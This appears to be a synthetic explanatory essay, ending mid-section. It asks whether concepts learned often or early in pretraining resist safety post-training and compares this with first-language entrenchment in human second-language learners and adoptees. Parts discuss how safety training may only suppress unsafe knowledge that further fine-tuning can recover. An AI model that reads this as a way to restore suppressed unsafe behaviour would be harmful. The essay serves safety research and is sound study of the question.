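# Do Frequent and Early Pretraining Concepts Resist Safety Post-Training? A Comparison with First-Language Entrenchment

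## What it means to rewrite something a model has learned

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers train it in two stages. In pretraining, the first and much longer stage, the model learns to predict a huge collection of text and picks up grammar, facts and styles, including much that an assistant should not repeat. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. Safety post-training is the part of post-training meant to make the model behave safely.

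Adults who start learning a second language (L2) learned their first (L1) much earlier and have used it for decades, and L1 habits of sound and grammar are said to persist. If concepts that appeared very often or very early in a model's pretraining persist in the same way, safety post-training may be unable to change them, though that depends on what counts as change.

### From raw text to an assistant

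The network consists of layers of small processing units, and each connection between units has a strength, called its weight. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as the adjustment of these weights whenever the model makes a mistake. In pretraining, the mistakes are errors in predicting text. The model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. If the token that comes next had probability $p$, the loss is $-\log p$, which is close to zero when $p$ is near 1 and grows as $p$ falls. Gradient descent calculates which way to adjust each weight to lower the loss, then moves all the weights a small step in those directions. The learning rate sets the size of the step.

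The last part of pretraining is now called midtraining. The objective stays the same, but the data are more carefully selected and the learning rate usually falls. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a typical case. Its developers moved from a web-heavy mix to long documents, reasoning, code and instruction following, and lowered the learning rate to 10% of its peak.

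Post-training has several steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model still learns to predict the next token, but on example dialogues, so that it learns to imitate a good assistant. The safety examples show an assistant turning down harmful requests. Direct preference optimization, as Laubrock (2026) defines it in *Represented but misread*, trains the model to prefer the better of two candidate answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, which are then scored, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores can come from human preferences (reinforcement learning from human feedback) or from an automatic checker, which suits mathematics and code. Unlearning is training or editing meant to remove particular knowledge.

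The training stages differ enormously in size. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil et al., 2026) compiles token counts for two open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, and the K2-Horizon developers published their own counts.

| Model | Pretraining tokens | Midtraining tokens | Post-training tokens | Before : after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
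| Olmo 3 7B | 5.93 trillion | 150 billion | 45 billion | about 135 : 1 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 8 trillion | 3.2 trillion | 37.5 billion | about 300 : 1 |
| K2-Horizon 375B | 15.1 trillion | 1.9 trillion | 330 billion (fine-tuning only) | about 50 : 1 |

The ratio is roughly 100:1 to 200:1, but it varies widely, and K2-Horizon shows that post-training can't be assumed to be a small, fixed share. The border between the first two columns also depends partly on labelling. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, assigns 1 trillion of Nemotron-4's 9 trillion tokens to midtraining, a far larger share than Olmo 3's.

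Post-training uses relatively little data, and only part of it concerns safety. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) itemises the data for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Three safety datasets supply about 90,000 of the 2.27 million fine-tuning examples, or 4%. Safety prompts account for about 6% of the 200,000 preference pairs, and the roughly 105,000 reinforcement-learning prompts have no safety category.

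### Between the prompt and the answer

When a model processes a prompt, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called an internal state, for every token position. A representation is a pattern in these numbers that encodes some property of the input, such as whether a noun is plural. The readout is how the model turns its representations into an answer.

He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, use the word for the very last step. Every token $v$ in the vocabulary has its own row of weights $w_v$, and the model scores the token by multiplying that row with the final hidden state $h$:

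$$\ell_v = h \cdot w_v$$

A higher score means a higher probability. For the prompt "The keys to the cabinet", they took the hidden state from an early snapshot of Pythia-1B, a small open model, and scored it with two readouts. "Is" scored higher than "are" with the readout from the same snapshot, but "are" scored higher with the readout from the end of training. So the early state already favored the correct verb under a readout the model had not yet learned. Laubrock uses "readout" more broadly, to mean the whole route from the represented text to the answer, including the layers where the positions of the question pick up information about the text. The broader sense is more useful here because post-training can change that route long before the final multiplication.

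To find out what a state encodes without going through the readout, researchers train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the property from the internal activity. He and colleagues call information "available" once a probe can decode it and "natively expressed" once the model's own answer reflects it. A successful probe does not establish that the model uses the information. Testing that requires an intervention, such as pushing the state along the probe's direction and watching whether the behaviour shifts. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend this causal test in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. If a probe fails, that is only weak evidence that the information is absent, since, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out, it may be there in a form that a linear classifier cannot recover.

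Plasticity is how readily a network as a whole changes in response to new material. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) study its decline over long training in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* The opposite problem is catastrophic forgetting, which *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models* (2026) describes as a sharp fall in performance on earlier tasks after updates on later ones. Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin (2013), in *The stability-plasticity dilemma*, place these two problems at opposite ends of one continuum. Entrenchment is a learned pattern's resistance to change because of how often, how early or how long the system used it, and it belongs at the end with too little plasticity.

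### Four grades of change

Suppose developers want a model to stop stating that Paris is the capital of France. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, use this fact to show that the scope of such a request is unclear, since the model might also have to stop stating that the Eiffel Tower stands in the capital of France. Even apart from scope, saying that the change "worked" can mean four things.

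In the weakest sense, rewriting something a model has learned means changing its answer, so that it now replies that it does not know. This change describes only the model's outputs on the prompts that were tested, and many mechanisms would produce it, including an external filter that leaves every weight unchanged. The model may still answer "Paris" when the question is paraphrased or asked in German.

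A change of readout goes further in. After the question, the model's states still encode Paris and a probe still finds it, but the route to the word no longer works, whatever the phrasing. Let $a$ be the distance and direction in which training moves the hidden state, and $b$ the same for a token's readout row. By the scoring rule above, the token's score then changes by the sum of three terms, a split that He and colleagues use:

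$$a \cdot w_v + h \cdot b + a \cdot b$$

The score of "Paris" can drop because the state changed, the readout row changed, or both, and we can't tell which from the score alone. In the narrow sense, a pure readout change is the case $a = 0$.

If the representation changes, the question about France no longer produces a state that encodes Paris, even if the readout stays intact. *TULIP* (2026), which presents an unlearning method, splits the production of a fact into formation and readout, and targets only formation. It uses as its ideal a model that never trained on the fact. Such a model can still turn a represented city into the city's name, but it lacks the step from France to Paris, so unlearning should remove that step. The four grades are therefore ordered by how much is gone, and a higher grade does not necessarily include the changes in the grades below it. A changed representation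 can also be merely scrambled. Yoon and colleagues call methods "obfuscation" if they distort the internal activity on a topic until the answers become unreliable, which can make a probe fail without removing what the model learned.

The strictest standard for erasure is that the knowledge does not return under further training. A relearning test trains the altered model some more and measures how quickly and fully the fact comes back. Any head start over a model that never had the fact is called savings. Savings suggest suppression, meaning that the knowledge remains but has stopped showing, and their absence suggests erasure. Because any model will learn that Paris is the capital of France from a text that states it, *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) uses facts that are independent of one another, retraining the model on some of the forgotten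 facts and testing it on the rest. This method can still mislead, since in the experiments of *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025), fine-tuning on questions about some people improved accuracy on questions about entirely different people. A returning fact is therefore weak evidence of suppression unless the test includes a comparison model that never knew the facts and gets the same extra training.

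Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the word "unlearning" for a standard of this last kind. Let $D$ be the training data and $F$ the part to forget. Exact unlearning means that the altered model follows the same probability distribution as models trained from scratch on $D$ without $F$; approximate unlearning allows some stated distance between the two distributions. *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) applies this idea using a population of retrained models, since separate retrainings also differ from each other. Under this standard, refusal, suppression and editing would need other names. Much of the literature calls all of them unlearning, so it helps to check which grade each experiment reached. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, uses a similar scale with three levels: behavioural suppression, representation-level attenuation and true forgetting. The scale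 has no separate level for the readout. This is a drawback for the present question because it would group a model whose representation survives behind a new readout with a model that merely declines one phrasing.

Changing a model's answer is enough for a fact like the capital of France, but not for dangerous knowledge in a model whose weights anyone can download, because further training could recover that knowledge.

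### Resistance needs pressure

It is tempting to say that whatever survives post-training has resisted it. Most of what survives was never under attack. A useful definition puts the pressure in:

$$\text{resistance} = \frac{\text{training pressure on the concept}}{\text{change in the concept}}$$

For a concept that nobody tried to change and that did not change, this is zero over zero, which is the right verdict.

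The loss function gives "pressure" a fairly concrete meaning. For the loss $-\log p$, the push on a token's score is the difference between the probability the model gave that token and the probability it should have given. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.95 where the training text has a refusal, the push on "Paris" is 0.95 downward. If the training text is about cooking and never asks about France, there is almost no push, so a model that still answers "Paris" afterward is not evidence that the answer resists training.

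Three things can make a concept look more resistant to post-training than it is. First, once the refusal has a probability near 1, hardly any gradient is left to change the model's internal representations. An intact representation of Paris may therefore reflect a lack of gradient rather than resistance to it, which is why resistance has to be measured grade by grade. Second, a low learning rate limits how much the model changes, whatever the concept. At a tenth of the peak rate, the same error moves the weights roughly a tenth as far. Some post-training objectives also contain a term that keeps the model near its starting point. Third, well-known facts start with higher probabilities. A fact to which the model gives 99% is 4.6 units of log-odds above even, while one at 60% is only 0.4 above, so the first has much further to fall even if both fall at the same speed. A fair comparison between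 frequent and rare facts has to match the starting point or report the whole curve.

### The comparison as an argument

Put as an argument, the comparison with a first language has three premises and a conclusion.

1. L1 patterns that a speaker used often or learned early resist later change.
2. The cause is general to learning systems and not special to the brain.
3. Pretraining followed by post-training meets the conditions under which that cause operates.
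4. So concepts that a model met often or early in pretraining limit what safety post-training can rewrite.

Premise 1 would be less plausible if speakers' L1 grammar or pronunciation shifted easily after some years among L2 speakers, or if frequent and early patterns changed as fast as rare and late ones. It could also fail in a subtler way, if the evidence for it shows only transfer, the effect of earlier learning on later learning. A Spanish accent in English shows transfer, but it doesn't show that the speaker's Spanish was under any pressure to change. An L2 learner usually adds a language, whereas safety post-training is supposed to alter what the model has already learned. So only L1 patterns that persist under pressure to change are comparable to resistance as defined above.

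Premise 2 is doubtful if the brain's age explains the difficulty of a late L2 even after researchers account for amount of use. It can also fail because of how artificial networks learn. The continuum that Mermillod and colleagues describe has catastrophic forgetting at one end, where a network overwrites what it learned first instead of entrenching it. If artificial networks mostly forget, or become entrenched only under some technical choice that modern language models do not share, then the cause is not general in the way the argument requires.

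The third premise combines frequency, early exposure and the size of the training stage, which ordinary training never separates. In a shuffled corpus, the first of $n$ mentions of a fact appears on average $1/(n+1)$ of the way through, so a fact with a million mentions appears almost at once and one with nine mentions about a tenth of the way in. Frequent concepts therefore appear early, in a stage that is also much larger than the next. Separating these factors takes deliberate experiments, such as the forked runs that Barez and colleagues describe, which start several continuations from one saved model and vary a single factor. The premise loses support if frequent facts change as quickly as rare ones under the same pressure, if moving the same exposures from early to late makes no difference, or if a model is as plastic at the end of pretraining as it was near the beginning.

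Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) support a version of the conclusion that frequent, early concepts resist safety post-training. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, they warn that values added only after pretraining can end up as "a thin overlay". Relearning tests would be evidence against the conclusion if frequent concepts, once removed, stayed away as reliably as rare ones. But the conclusion could be true even if the premises are false. Pretraining concepts might resist for reasons that don't apply to language learners, for example because so much else in the network depends on them. Safety post-training might also leave them in place simply because 4% of a small stage is not much training.

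## How a first language resists and shapes a second

English speakers learning French often say *je souvent vais* for "I often go" instead of *je vais souvent*, putting the adverb where English has it. Like a Spanish accent in English, this error shows transfer rather than resistance, because French lessons aren't meant to change the learner's English. Researchers have done much less work on whether the English habit would survive an attempt to change it.

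### What entrenchment means

The Unified Competition Model explains how people learn first and second languages by the same processes. It grew out of 1980s research on cues, the features of a sentence that help a listener work out who did what. Cues can conflict. In *The logic of the unified model*, MacWhinney gives the ungrammatical sentence "the ball are chasing the boys". Word order suggests that the ball is the chaser, while the plural verb and common sense point to the boys. Listeners are slow to decide and split almost evenly between the two.

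A cue gets its strength from its validity in the speech a person has heard:

$$\text{validity} = \text{availability} \times \text{reliability}$$

Availability is how often a cue is present when the listener needs it, and reliability is how often it gives the right answer. Beginners depend heavily on available cues, but in adult native speakers, a cue's strength depends only on its reliability. Dutch children, for example, rely on word order until after age 8, when they start giving priority to the form of the pronoun, a rarer but more reliable cue. So even within a first language, a frequent and early habit can give way to a better one, which is evidence against simply equating frequency with resistance to change.

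Caldwell-Harris and MacWhinney (2023), in *Age effects in second language acquisition*, trace entrenchment to the repeated use of a form in communication, which makes the form more automatic and ties it more closely to other knowledge. MacWhinney describes the same process in the brain. At birth the cortex is not committed to particular linguistic patterns, and over the following years more and more of it becomes committed to those of L1. These accounts describe how a form becomes strong. The theory also predicts that a strong form will be hard to change, but that prediction needs separate evidence.

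The adverb error is negative transfer, in which the stronger English word order overrides the weaker French one. Transfer can also help. Hernandez, Li and MacWhinney (2005), in *The emergence of competing modules in bilingualism*, note that words with similar spellings in both languages, such as "tomato" and *tomate*, are easier to process. Some L2 patterns have no L1 counterpart. English marks very little case or gender on its nouns, so an English speaker has nothing to transfer to the German endings, which are still hard because the German system is complicated. Difficulty with a second language therefore does not by itself show that the first is entrenched.

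Negative transfer can last for decades. In *Selective Attention and Transfer Phenomena in L2 Acquisition*, Ellis (2006) retells one of MacWhinney's early cases, a German psychologist who had lived in the United States for thirty years, had an American spouse and had written textbooks in English. He still interpreted simple English sentences the German way, relying on agreement and on which noun referred to something living, and he largely ignored word order when it conflicted with those cues. This is a single case, and in a study of Dutch and English bilinguals that Ellis also describes, people gradually came to use cues more as the second language does as their exposure to it grew, so their first-language habits were not fixed.

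A second language can also change the first. Caldwell-Harris and MacWhinney attribute the erosion of immigrants' first language largely to second-language patterns intruding on it, and *It's input that matters most, not age* points out that bilinguals can develop a foreign accent in their native language. Adults' first languages can therefore change without anyone trying to change them.

The closest thing to actual rewriting in this literature is an anecdote about the word "jelly". A new meaning has to take the place of an old one, which puts pressure on the old meaning. Ginny Gathercole grew up in America, where jelly is a fruit spread, and married an Englishman, for whom it is a wobbling dessert. After long periods in Britain, she was staying with friends in Edinburgh when her host asked for some jelly from the cupboard, and she sent her daughter for a jar of the spread. Ellis explains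 the slip by proactive inhibition, in which an old association interferes with a new one. On his account, both memories fade, but the old meaning can become dominant again as time passes since the last practice with the new one. He illustrates this with a schematic curve, not measurements. For more than a century, memory experiments have also found the opposite effect, in which learning a new association makes people worse at recalling the old one.

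### When the learner stops noticing

Some features of a second language, such as the English past-tense ending, seem to make no impression on learners even after they have heard them thousands of times. Ellis attributes this to learned attention, in which people learn from experience which cues are worth attending to and carry those habits into the new language.

He illustrates this with an experiment by Chapman and Robbins (1990), in which students predicted a fictitious stock market. In the first phase, the market rose whenever stock A rose, while stock B made no difference. In the second phase, the market rose whenever A rose together with a new stock, C, or B rose together with another new stock, D. C and D therefore had the same record, but the students rated C at 31 and D at 77 as predictors of a rising market, on a scale from −100 to +100. Having learned that A was enough to predict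 a rise, they had little reason to learn about C, an effect psychologists call blocking.

The standard measure of how well a cue predicts an outcome is the difference between two probabilities:

$$\Delta P = P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{cue}) - P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{no cue})$$

Over all the trials, this was 0.57 for both C and D. The ratings make more sense if people compare only the trials that share the older stock. The market always rose when A and C went up together and also when A went up alone, so C adds 1 − 1 = 0. It always rose when B and D went up together but never when B went up alone, so D adds 1 − 0 = 1. The actual ratings lie between these extremes.

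Time words can lead learners to overlook verb endings, as stock A did with stock C. In *Hier nous sommes allés au cinéma* ("Yesterday we went to the movies"), *hier* already places the event in the past, so the listener can ignore the verb's tense. Children learning their first language pick up such adverbs rather late, so the adverbs compete less with verb endings for their attention. An adult already knows that languages have words for "yesterday" and looks for those.

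Blocking differs from negative transfer in that the learner leaves the French ending out rather than putting an English form in its place. It also differs from entrenchment, because the obstacle is a lack of learning about the new cue, and Ellis warns that any amount of extra input might then achieve nothing. Teachers get around blocking by pointing the endings out. The stock-market experiment also bears on early exposure, because C and D appeared equally often and only what the students had learned beforehand differed. It therefore separates the order of learning from the amount of exposure more clearly than any study of immigrants can.

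Learners also neglect many endings because they are hard to hear, rather than because of blocking. When researchers cut grammatical function words out of recorded speech and played them alone, native speakers recognised at most 40% to 50% of them. Ellis also cites an analysis by Goldschneider and DeKeyser (2001), which pooled twelve studies with 924 learners of English. The order in which learners acquired endings correlated more strongly with how easy the endings were to perceive (0.63) than with how frequent they were (0.44).

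### Building a second system

Some adults become fluent in a second language, which would be hard to explain if an entrenched L1 were only an obstacle. The theory therefore includes protective factors, two of which relate directly to entrenchment.

Resonance is the strengthening that comes from links among L2 forms. An English speaker who learns the Spanish word *obrero* ("worker") can connect it with *obra* ("work") and its ending with those of *panadero* ("baker") and *zapatero* ("shoemaker"). Each word then helps the learner recall the others without relying on English. Spelling, songs and poems add more links.

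Decoupling lets a learner reach the meaning of a second-language word without going through L1. Hernandez and colleagues describe how a beginner attaches *tortuga* to the English word "turtle" and reaches the meaning only through English, which they call parasitism. With practice, a direct link from *tortuga* to the meaning forms and grows stronger. Conversation and thinking in Spanish both help. They expect that a late learner's direct link will never quite match the English one, because English keeps getting stronger too.

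Resonance makes the Spanish network denser and decoupling makes it more independent, but neither process needs to weaken English. A successful learner ends up with two working systems and can switch back to English. By analogy, a model that had learned a safe way of answering while keeping an unsafe one intact might still be able to switch back to the unsafe one.

### One critical age or a steady decline

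People who start a second language later usually end up less proficient. If entrenchment is the reason, the ability to learn a second language should fall gradually as the first gets more practice. A critical period, a stretch of life during which learning works best, would instead cause a sharp drop if it ended abruptly.

Final proficiency is a poor guide to which of these is right. If the ability to learn grammar collapsed at 15 and mastering a language took ten years, someone who started at 6 would have only nine years to learn before the collapse. Final scores would then start to drop for people who began after 5, even though the ability stayed intact until 15. Tests early in learning are no better, because adults learn faster than children in the first months.

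Hartshorne, Tenenbaum and Pinker (2018), in *A critical period for second language acquisition*, tried to get around this with a very large sample. They put a short grammar quiz online that guessed the visitor's native language and English dialect, and people shared it more than 300,000 times on Facebook. This gave them usable answers from 669,498 people, whom they scored on 95 items. The main analysis covered 246,497 people who grew up with English only, 45,067 immersion learners, who had either grown up bilingual or learned English mainly in an English-speaking country, and 266,701 non-immersion learners, who had spent little or no time in one. They modelled a person's grammatical skill $g$ at age $t$ as

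$$g(t) = 1 - \exp\left(-\int_{t_0}^{t} E\,r(s)\,ds\right)$$

where $t_0$ is the age at which the person started English, $r(s)$ is the learning rate at age $s$, and $E$ adjusts for how much English each kind of learner hears. Skill rises quickly at first and then levels off near 1. The learning rate could stay constant up to some age and then fall, steeply or gently, and the fitting procedure looked for the age that best matched the scores.

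In the best-fitting model, the rate of language learning began to decline at 17.4 years. This model explained 89% of the variation, against 66% for one with a constant rate. Because full mastery took around thirty years, people still had to start by about age 10 to 12 to match those who had been bilingual from birth.

Two later analyses disagree about the sharp break. *Critical Period Claim Revisited* (van der Slik, Schepens and colleagues, 2021) refitted the same data separately for each type of learner. *More evidence from over 1.1 million subjects* (Chen and Hartshorne, 2021) extended the sample to 1.13 million people, accounted for each question's difficulty and allowed smoother curves.

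| Analysis | Learners | Age at which the learning rate drops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hartshorne and colleagues | all groups, one curve | 17.4 |
| Chen and Hartshorne | all groups, four versions of the analysis | 17.9 to 18.3 (95% intervals between 17.0 and 19.4) |
| van der Slik and colleagues | monolinguals, bilinguals, early immersion learners | no break, steady decline |
| van der Slik and colleagues | non-immersion learners | 18.6 |
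| van der Slik and colleagues | later immersion learners | 19.0 |

Chen and Hartshorne come closest to a reply from Hartshorne's side, but they published a few months before the reanalysis and were answering earlier critics. They make a good case that the drop is not an artefact of the original curve or of the scoring. However, they still estimate one learning rate for everybody, and van der Slik and colleagues object to pooling the groups. A single critical age for all learners now looks doubtful, though both sides find a change at 18 or 19 in people who learn English later or outside an English-speaking country.

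Smaller studies can't settle the matter. Vanhove (2013), in *The Critical Period Hypothesis in Second Language Acquisition*, reanalysed two datasets that seemed to show the same critical period across languages and found that the pattern did not hold up in both. Hartshorne and colleagues drew samples of 69 people, the size of the best-known early study, from their own data and got very different results from one sample to the next.

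The dispute matters for entrenchment because Hartshorne and colleagues argue that a plateau up to age 17 rules out interference that builds up gradually with L1 use, though they leave open that interference might set in abruptly. The steady decline in the reanalysis fits entrenchment better, but it also appears in monolinguals, who have no earlier language that could interfere. Monolinguals all start at birth, so their scores can't separate the effect of age from that of years of practice. Even so, a decline that also appears in people without an L2 is weak evidence that L1 interferes with L2.

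### Other reasons why late learners do worse

The brain may become less able to learn language as it matures, whatever it has learned before. The best test of this comes from people who learned their first language late, such as deaf people who met a sign language only after early childhood, because they had no entrenched language to overcome. DeKeyser (2018), in *The critical period hypothesis*, reports that studies of American Sign Language as a first language show learning capacity declining strongly with age, over about the same age range as in second-language learners. Mayberry, in *Rethinking the critical period for language*, likewise describes final attainment declining steadily the longer a child goes without exposure to a language, whether it is the child's first or a later one. This is the hardest evidence for an entrenchment theory to explain. It isn't decisive, because a childhood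 without accessible language may do damage that a childhood in another language does not, and DeKeyser notes that Mayberry and Kluender regard the declines in first- and second-language learning as quite different phenomena.

Late learners also hear less of the new language. Caldwell-Harris and MacWhinney cite a finding that people who started L2 earlier get a much greater share of their daily language exposure in it. Even bilinguals from birth score slightly below monolinguals in the quiz data, and Hartshorne and colleagues can account for the gap by assuming that bilinguals hear 63% as much English. *It's input that matters most, not age* describes an older study of Italian immigrants that is more relevant to entrenchment. It compared two groups who had started English at about age 6. Both had a foreign accent, and its strength depended on how often they still spoke Italian. Starting age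 can't explain that difference, which suggests that current use of L1 matters as well as past use.

Chen and Hartshorne are cautious about attributing their result to input, because the chance that a person reports English as a primary language falls smoothly with starting age, at least up to 30, with no abrupt change near 18. They add that causation could run either way, since people who learn a language badly may avoid it.

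School changes both the amount and the kind of exposure. A child who arrives young spends hours a day in L2 lessons and learns to read and write in the L2. Many people leave school at 18 or 19, and van der Slik and colleagues interpret the remaining breaks in their curves this way. But school alone is not enough. Caldwell-Harris and MacWhinney report that children who took foreign-language classes for a few hours a week from age 8 to 14 did no better than those who took them from 11 to 14.

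Motivation also changes with age. Children want to fit in with their classmates, while an adult who works and socializes in L1 may not need more than workable English. Some adults keep an accent as part of who they are. Those who integrate fully, through marriage, work or religion, can become highly proficient. In the quiz data, the best quarter of people who started after 20 scored within the range of native speakers.

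Caldwell-Harris and MacWhinney call age an "organizing variable" because arriving young leads to all these other things. That seems right, so we can't tell from the age data how much of the difficulty is due to entrenchment, and nobody can randomly assign children to emigrate at 5 or 15.

### People who lost their first language

Ordinary second-language learners keep using their first language, so it is hard to tell whether an old pattern lasts because it was learned early or because it is still practiced. International adoption removes the practice, as when a child who has heard only Korean moves to a family that speaks only French or Dutch and abruptly stops hearing Korean. *Irreversible specialization for speech perception in early international adoptees* gives this as the reason for studying adoptees rather than bilinguals, whose two languages constantly affect each other.

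The first results from adoptees suggested that they retained nothing of their first language. Hernandez and colleagues describe a brain-imaging study by Pallier and colleagues of eight young adults whom French families had adopted from Korea between the ages of 3 and 8. All of them said they had completely forgotten Korean, and they spoke French like native speakers. Korean words produced the same brain activity in them as Polish or Japanese. Hernandez and colleagues conclude that L1 entrenchment drops quickly once input stops, and that this allowed the children to learn French with little difficulty. On this reading, entrenchment depends on continued use. However, the sample was small, and hearing words is not a demanding test of what the brain can still do with them.

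A more specific test gave a different result. In *Past experience shapes ongoing neural patterns for language*, Pierce, Chen and colleagues (2015) summarise their earlier work on children from China who had stopped hearing Chinese at 12.8 months on average. More than ten years later, the children spoke only French and remembered no Chinese. But when they listened to a sound feature that exists in Chinese and not in French, their brain activity matched that of Chinese–French bilinguals and not that of French monolinguals.

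The 2015 experiment is harder to interpret. Thirty-five adoptees, bilinguals and monolinguals listened to invented French-sounding words and pressed a button when one matched a word from one or two places earlier. Accuracy was 94% for the adoptees, 92% for the bilinguals and 90% for the monolinguals, with no reliable difference. The monolinguals relied more on left frontal areas typical of verbal memory, while the adoptees, like the bilinguals, also used regions linked to attention and control. The adoptees' pattern could be a trace of Chinese or an effect of starting French a year or two late, and Pierce and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

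Relearning studies give better evidence because they measure what people can do. *Early development of abstract language knowledge* (Choi, Cutler and Broersma, 2017) studied 29 adults whom Dutch families had adopted from Korea between the ages of 3 months and nearly 6 years. The adoptees were 32 on average at the time of the study, and none had learned Korean since adoption. A comparison group of 29 Dutch adults matched them in age, education, visits to Korea and number of languages. The adoptees showed no advantage in conscious knowledge on a test of Korean childhood words, where they got 46% right and the controls got 48%.

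Everyone then trained on a distinction that Dutch lacks. Korean has three kinds of "t", which differ in pitch and in the puff of air after the consonant, and choosing the wrong one can turn "daughter" into "moon" or "mask". The training consisted of 13 sessions of 75 trials each, spread over 10 to 12 days. In each trial, participants heard a made-up word, chose which "t" it began with and learned whether they were right. Both groups did equally poorly at first, but the adoptees then improved faster, mostly in the first half of the training. Korean listeners judged that the adoptees' pronunciation of the sounds also improved more, although the training had not included speaking.

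The two groups did equally well at telling apart sounds from various languages, so a generally better ear doesn't explain the adoptees' advantage. The fifteen adoptees who had left Korea at 17 months or later, when they would already have been talking, did no better than the fourteen who had left before they were 6 months old. With so few people, only a large difference would have been visible, but the result doesn't support the idea that more early exposure leaves a stronger trace.

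Other studies mostly agree. Children adopted from India into American families were at first no better than other children at hearing an Indian sound contrast, but they did better after both groups had a short training session. The one exception is a study of students who had been learning Korean for about two years, in which adoptees from Korea heard the sounds no better than their classmates. Choi and colleagues suggest that the adoptees' advantage appears mainly at the start of relearning.

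This evidence of retention is limited to speech sounds. The childhood-word test found no trace of vocabulary, but it tested only whether the adoptees recognized the words, not how quickly they could relearn them. These studies did not test grammar, so the adoptees' advantage in learning to hear Korean consonants does not show that they retained the language as a whole.

Older children can keep much more. Caldwell-Harris and MacWhinney cite a study by Schmid of Jewish refugees who left Germany between the ages of 11 and 15 and joined English-speaking families. They retained German even though some had no contact with it for up to fifty years. Both they and the adoptees had learned their first language from birth, so being first cannot explain why one group kept it and the other lost it. The refugees had used German for much longer, had gone to school in it, and were closer to adulthood. Caldwell-Harris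 and MacWhinney suggest that literacy builds a denser network of links that can stay active without new input. The comparison doesn't show which of these differences mattered, but it is evidence that early exposure alone is not enough to cause lasting resistance. A first language can also fade without adoption, as about a quarter of children from bilingual homes end up speaking only the language of school.

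### Measuring what is left

The adoptees' faster progress is an example of savings, and savings have a simple formula. If $n_{\text{relearn}}$ is the number of steps that a former speaker needs to reach some target and $n_{\text{naive}}$ is the number that a person with no such history needs, then

$$S = 1 - \frac{n_{\text{relearn}}}{n_{\text{naive}}}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Dutch controls take 12 sessions to identify 80% of the Korean consonants correctly and adoptees take 9. Then $S = 1 - 9/12 = 0.25$, so the forgotten language saves a quarter of the training. If both groups needed 12 sessions, $S$ would be zero. A negative value would mean that the old learning slowed the adoptees down. Choi and colleagues gave everyone the same training and compared the improvement, so their results are evidence of savings but do not give a value for $S$.

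The formula measures speed, so comparing final scores can't replace it. Two groups that have studied long enough may reach the same level even if one got there much sooner. This may be why the adoptees in the two-year Korean course showed no advantage. The choice of naive learners matters just as much, because without the Dutch controls, the adoptees' fast progress might only mean that the consonants were easy.

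### Language learner or adoptee?

A language model after pretraining resembles an adoptee in one respect, because the web text stops and new material replaces it. But an L2 learner keeps speaking L1 at home or thinking in it, so its entrenchment doesn't fade.

The adoptees in the Dutch study had heard Korean for 22 months on average and then Dutch for about thirty years, a ratio of roughly 1 to 16. For a language model, the ratio of pretraining to post-training is more like 100 to 1. Time is only a crude measure of the amount of language, but a person with that ratio would have spoken Korean for thirty years and then spent less than four months among Dutch speakers, and it would be no surprise if they still spoke Korean. The refugees are a better match than the infant adoptees in that they had a well-developed first language when the input stopped, but they too spent far longer with English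 than they had with German.

Adoption and safety training also put different pressure on what was learned first. Adoptive parents replace Korean with Dutch, but they do not usually ask a question in Korean and correct the Korean answer. Safety training does something like that when it trains a model to respond differently to a request than it would have before. Gathercole's jelly example is closer to safety training than either kind of language learner is, because the cue stays the same and the right response changes.

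Which comparison fits better depends on the concept. Knowledge of chemistry that could help someone make a poison also helps a model answer harmless homework questions, and post-training on such questions keeps it in use, like the Italian that the immigrant speaks at home. A habit of replying with insults has hardly any use in an assistant's training data, so it is closer to the adoptee's Korean. It should disappear from ordinary behaviour, perhaps leaving some savings in relearning. If the human evidence carries over, how much a concept is still used during post-training should matter at least as much as how often or how early it appeared in pretraining.

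## Whether neural networks show the same resistance

Artificial neural networks don't age biologically, so their ability to learn changes only if training changes it or the designers reduce it, for example by lowering the learning rate. They are therefore a good test of the second premise, that entrenchment comes from learning and not from an ageing brain. If early patterns resist change in a network too, biology can't be the whole explanation. Otherwise, a first language and pretraining may have little in common except that both come first.

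### Words that came first

People read and name words they learned as small children faster than words they learned later. Psychologists call this the age-of-acquisition effect. Ellis and Lambon Ralph (2000), in *Age of acquisition effects in adult lexical processing reflect loss of plasticity*, reproduced this effect in small artificial networks trained by backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how much each weight contributed to an error. (This is A. W. Ellis, not the Ellis who wrote on learned attention.)

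*Age of Acquisition Effects in Word Reading and Other Tasks* (Zevin and Seidenberg, 2002) describes a network trained on strings of ones and zeros, where the correct output was the input with a random 10% of its digits changed. Some input-output pairs were in the training set from the start, and others were added later. At the end of training, the network made fewer errors on the early pairs than on late pairs that had appeared equally often in total. The early pairs had an advantage even over late pairs that had appeared much more often.

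Ellis and Lambon Ralph kept the early pairs in the training set when they added the late ones, which they call "cumulative and interleaved" training. The human counterpart is an adult who learns new words while still using the old ones every day, rather than the adoptee who stops hearing Korean.

The experiment also shows less resistance than it seems to. Ellis and Lambon Ralph examined the hidden units, which lie between input and output, and found that the network had become less plastic and distinguished the late pairs less well. Nothing in the later training contradicted the early pairs, so there was hardly any pressure on them to change. The result is good evidence that a network can learn late material badly, but it doesn't show whether the early material would have resisted an attempt to rewrite it.

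### Why a confident unit stops learning

The usual explanation for this loss of plasticity starts from the shape of a curve. Each unit in these networks adds up its inputs to a number $z$ and outputs

$$a = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

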